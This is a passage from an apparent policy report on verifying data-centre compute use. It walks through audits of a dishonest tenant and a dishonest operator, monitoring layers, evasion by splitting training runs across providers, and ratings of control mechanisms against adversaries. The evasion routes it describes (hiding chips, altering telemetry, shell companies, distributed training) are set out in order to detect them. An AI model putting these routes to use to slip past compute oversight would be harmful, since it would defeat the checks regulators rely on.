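| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features on the chip | Record or sign what the chip runs | Current chips may not be secure enough, and the verifier may not trust their maker |
| Network taps | Intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware beside the chips |
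| Physical sensors | Measure power and similar signals, to check that verified work adds up to the total | They need many devices and a trusted computer cluster for re-running work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Let employees report violations safely | A small, loyal group may keep a secret |
| Staff interviews | Look for answers that conflict with the declaration | Some people can lie without being caught |
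| National intelligence | Gather evidence through informants, hacking and intercepted communications | Other countries can't easily check it |

Baker and colleagues expect that a determined operator could get round the three technical layers until researchers have developed them much further. The three layers that depend on people are available sooner, but it is uncertain how well they would work.

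Network taps are the one technical layer the earlier methods have not covered. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a design in which the operator stores the data that crosses the cluster's network and the verifier stores hashes of it. On deliberately pessimistic assumptions, a cluster of 100,000 H100-generation GPUs would need 1,260 petabytes of storage. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of a data centre that size. The design checks only for undeclared work, so the auditor would need another way to check that the declared work was lawful.

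### The audit with a dishonest tenant

In the first version of the case, the operator is honest and the owner of the chatbot is not. The tenant spends half its chip-hours training a model it has not declared. It controls all the software on its bare machines, but not the bill, the network outside its servers or the building's power supply. The operator and the auditor work together:

1. **Ownership.** The operator checks the tenant's owners against company registries and sanctions lists, and asks whether a business of this kind would need 1,000 H100s. It has to trust the registries and some of the tenant's own documents. A mismatch leads to a request for more documents. Avellar and Grunewald expect this check to fail against a sophisticated tenant, which could set up or buy a company with a plausible need for the chips. If the check does reveal a parent company in China, the tenant's 15.8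 million TPP is over the remote-access limit whatever the chips are running.
2. **Chip-hours.** The bill and the allocation records both give 720,000 chip-hours. The auditor trusts the operator, which would lose money by recording too few. If the two records disagreed, the auditor would ask for the control-plane logs.
3. **Tokens.** The tenant declares 1.3 trillion tokens, which account for about 360,000 chip-hours at the measured speed. The auditor has to trust the tenant's count for now. The shortfall leads to a question, because the chatbot may simply have had few users at night.
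4. **Power.** Meters on the supply to the tenant's racks show that the chips were working hard at night, not waiting. A classifier labels the pattern as training. The auditor trusts the operator's meters and the tests behind the classifier. Where undeclared training is rare, most such alarms may be false, so this one leads to a further check and not to suspension.
5. **Network traffic.** The tenant's servers exchanged large amounts of data with one another at night and sent little to customers. The auditor again trusts the operator's equipment. This is a useful second check because it does not depend on the power readings. The operator now asks the tenant for a written explanation.
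6. **A demonstration.** The auditor asks the tenant to run the declared chatbot under observation, and to supply attestation reports from machines chosen at random. This requires trust in Nvidia and the maker of the main processor. If the tenant refuses, the operator can suspend it under the contract and report it to the regulator.

By the fifth step, the auditor has good evidence that the tenant's declaration was false and that the undeclared work resembled training. The hours were too few for a run of 10^25 operations, so the tenant may not have broken any law about training. The auditor also doesn't know what model the tenant trained, or on what data.

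### The audit with a dishonest operator

In the second version, a dishonest operator has overstated its API traffic and is using some of the chips assigned to that service to train its own model. The chip-hours in the first table look the same, but the operator wrote most of the records they are based on and could have altered the telemetry too.

The auditor therefore starts again and counts only the hours backed by evidence the operator could not have written.

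| Check | Evidence | Whom the auditor has to trust | What an alarm triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many chips does the operator have? | Suppliers' delivery records, inspections and signed identity checks | Suppliers, Nvidia and the inspectors | A request for resale and repair papers, then a search for other sites |
| Did the API service do the declared work? | A re-run sample of outputs, and token counts from customers | The auditor's test hardware and the customers | A larger sample; until that is complete, the hours count as unexplained |
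| Did the chips do anything else? | Power sensors that the auditor installed and sealed | Whoever built and inspected the sensors | A test with known training, then an unannounced visit |
| Which software did tenants load? | Attestation reports, with seals and cameras on the servers | The chip makers, and the seals | An inspection of the server and a new challenge |
| Do employees' accounts agree with the declaration? | Private interviews and whistleblower reports | The employees | A search for independent confirmation |

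Suppose the suppliers' records show 11,000 H100s, not 10,000, and the operator can't explain the difference. The missing 1,000 chips could have run for 720,000 chip-hours. The total rises to 7.92 million chip-hours and the unexplained share to 14%, or about 1.6 × 10^24 operations. The discrepancy adds twice as many hours as the original remainder, so the auditor should count the chips before studying what they ran.

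Power sensors might detect training by the operator. But the operator runs the machines that produce the reference recordings, so the auditor has to watch the recordings being made, as Kimpson recommends.

Measuring total energy would not be enough for the auditor to confirm the remainder. Kimpson and colleagues' lowest figure for A100s is 5.9% of capacity. If even that figure applied to these 10,000 H100s, the hidden work could reach 1.5 × 10^24 operations, three times the remainder.

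Employees may therefore provide the best evidence about the operator's own work. Baker and colleagues list who would probably know about undeclared use of a cluster: the engineers doing the work, the managers who ordered it, the staff who run the cluster, and anyone who helped to deceive the monitors. An interviewer could show an engineer the part of the declaration about their project and ask whether it is accurate. To protect whistleblowers, the verifier could invite many employees to its own office, for visits of equal length, so that the operator can't tell who reported something. The auditor should confirm an allegation before acting on it, especially if the programme pays rewards.

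### Respond to an unclear result

Many alarms will be ambiguous, and shutting down a data centre because of one would be very costly. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of increasingly severe responses. The verifier would first ask for clarification, then carry out a focused investigation, then demand more intrusive checks of the relevant part of the data centre, and only then require a temporary pause or impose a partial penalty. They note that in nuclear inspections a refusal to cooperate can itself count as a sign of a violation. An audit agreement could adopt the same rule, so that an operator gains nothing by refusing access.

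The auditor may also have to decide whether the operator or the tenant is to blame. Baker and colleagues propose judging this by a duty to report, since a cloud operator can usually notice a violation on its machines before an outside verifier does. If the operator reports the tenant promptly, suspicion falls mainly on the tenant; otherwise the operator may be complicit. This is a reasonable starting point, but an operator can also miss a violation honestly, which could easily happen on bare-metal machines.

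### Work divided among several providers

A regulator could miss a large project even if the unexplained share were zero in every data centre, because a customer can divide its work among several providers. Suppose a developer rents 700 H100s from each of five unconnected operators. Each operator sees a tenant with 11.1 million TPP, just under the remote-access limit. At 40% utilisation, 700 chips would need almost 14 months to perform 10^25 operations, so none of the operators has much reason to expect a run of that size. Together, the 3,500 chips have 55 million TPP and could perform that many operations in 83 days.

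Heim and colleagues compare splitting a training run across providers to structuring, in which money launderers split a large payment into smaller ones to avoid a reporting rule. They argue that the biggest runs can only be split so far, because it is difficult to find more than ten providers with enough capacity and harder to use them all without anyone noticing. However, *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that newer training methods need much less communication between sites, which makes dividing a run considerably more feasible. In one run over the internet, the sites synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Providers might detect such a run from the amount of data and the internet addresses involved, but according to the paper this would probably be difficult unless they share information.

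Inference is easier to divide, because copies of a model can answer different users without exchanging data. Ten small providers with 100 chips each would serve customers about as well as one provider with 1,000. The difficulty of finding ten large providers therefore wouldn't stop someone from splitting up the work, and the sites would exchange no regular traffic that an auditor could detect.

In his study of hardware, Ansari notes that billing and chip-hour records are usable now, but each provider's records cover only its own business. They also leave out chips that a company keeps on its own premises. Someone has to combine the providers' records to see the whole project. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes a way for providers to share information to identify a customer buying from several of them. Avellar and Grunewald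 suggest modelling this sharing on the rules that let banks share signs of fraud.

Avellar and Grunewald also describe the audit that would supply the figures. Twice a year, each provider would calculate every large customer's computation as

peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips,

and check the result against the chip-hours it billed. Their proposal predates the November remote-access rule. To help enforce that rule too, the shared records would need to include:

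- the customer's ultimate parent company and anyone else who controls it
- the type and number of chips it held in each hour
- the data centre where those chips were
- what the customer said it was running, and whether the provider's checks agreed.

These records don't include prompts or model weights, but providers could still learn a good deal from them about their competitors' customers. It would be safer to send the records to a regulator or a neutral body that returns only the matches. Matching will fail if the customer uses shell companies whose common owner none of the providers has found. It also depends on each provider recognising training on its own chips, as Rahman and Tajdari point out, because combining five wrong classifications gives a wrong total.

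### Ansari's ratings

The twenty mechanisms that Ansari rated include token accounting, attestation, rate limits and output filters. For the two adversary roles that matter most in this audit, the number of mechanisms he judged adequate falls quickly as the adversary becomes more capable:

| Dishonest party | Low capability | Medium capability | State-level capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user who sends requests to a model | 13 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
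| The party that runs the model | 9 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The tenant in the worked case belongs in the second row because it runs its own model on rented machines. Vendors designed many of these mechanisms to control people who use a model through an API, so these controls offer much less protection against someone who installs a model and can turn them off.

Ansari rated 17 of the 20 measures inadequate against a state-level operator. The other three were partly adequate: attestation of inference in a TEE, cryptographic signatures on an AI agent's use of tools, and rate limits. A state might obtain the keys that the first two rely on. Rate limits restrict only work that passes through someone else's platform.

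These ratings are one researcher's judgement, and the reliability check was small. A second person re-rated seven of the twenty mechanisms, agreed exactly on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.74 with partial credit for near-misses and 0.53 without it. The second person rated only how ready each mechanism is for use, not how well it would resist an adversary, so the numbers in the table come from the first researcher alone.

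Ansari also rated each mechanism separately, whereas the audit of the dishonest operator combines checks. The audit's strongest evidence came from suppliers' records, which are not among the twenty mechanisms he rated. His result is a good reason not to rely on an API vendor's own controls when auditing a state, but it does not show that every combination of checks would fail.

### What the audit report may state

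Each finding should state the period it covers, the assumptions behind any calculation, and whom the auditor trusted. The left column gives examples of findings that the evidence could support, and the right column gives stronger claims that it could not support.

| The report may state | The report may not state |
|---|---|
| Inspectors found 10,000 H100s in the building on a given date, and the chips' signed identities matched the suppliers' records | The operator has no other chips |
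| The operator's records assign 1,000 chips to this tenant for 720 hours | The tenant was the final user of the chips |
| Verified work accounts for 95% of chip-hours at the measured speed, or 86% if the API service ran 20% faster | 95% of the work was lawful |
| The unexplained hours could hold about 5 × 10^23 operations at 40% utilisation | The developer did not cross the 10^25 threshold, since it could have used other months or other sites |
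| All 459 randomly chosen outputs matched the declared model, so at 99% confidence fewer than 1% of the recorded outputs were false | The chips produced no other outputs, or no harmful ones |
| Every chip that the auditor challenged returned a valid attestation report | The chips ran only approved software all month |
| Power and network readings at night were inconsistent with the declared chatbot and resembled training | The tenant trained a dangerous model |
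| The providers that shared records found no other large account with the same owner | The customer rented no chips elsewhere |
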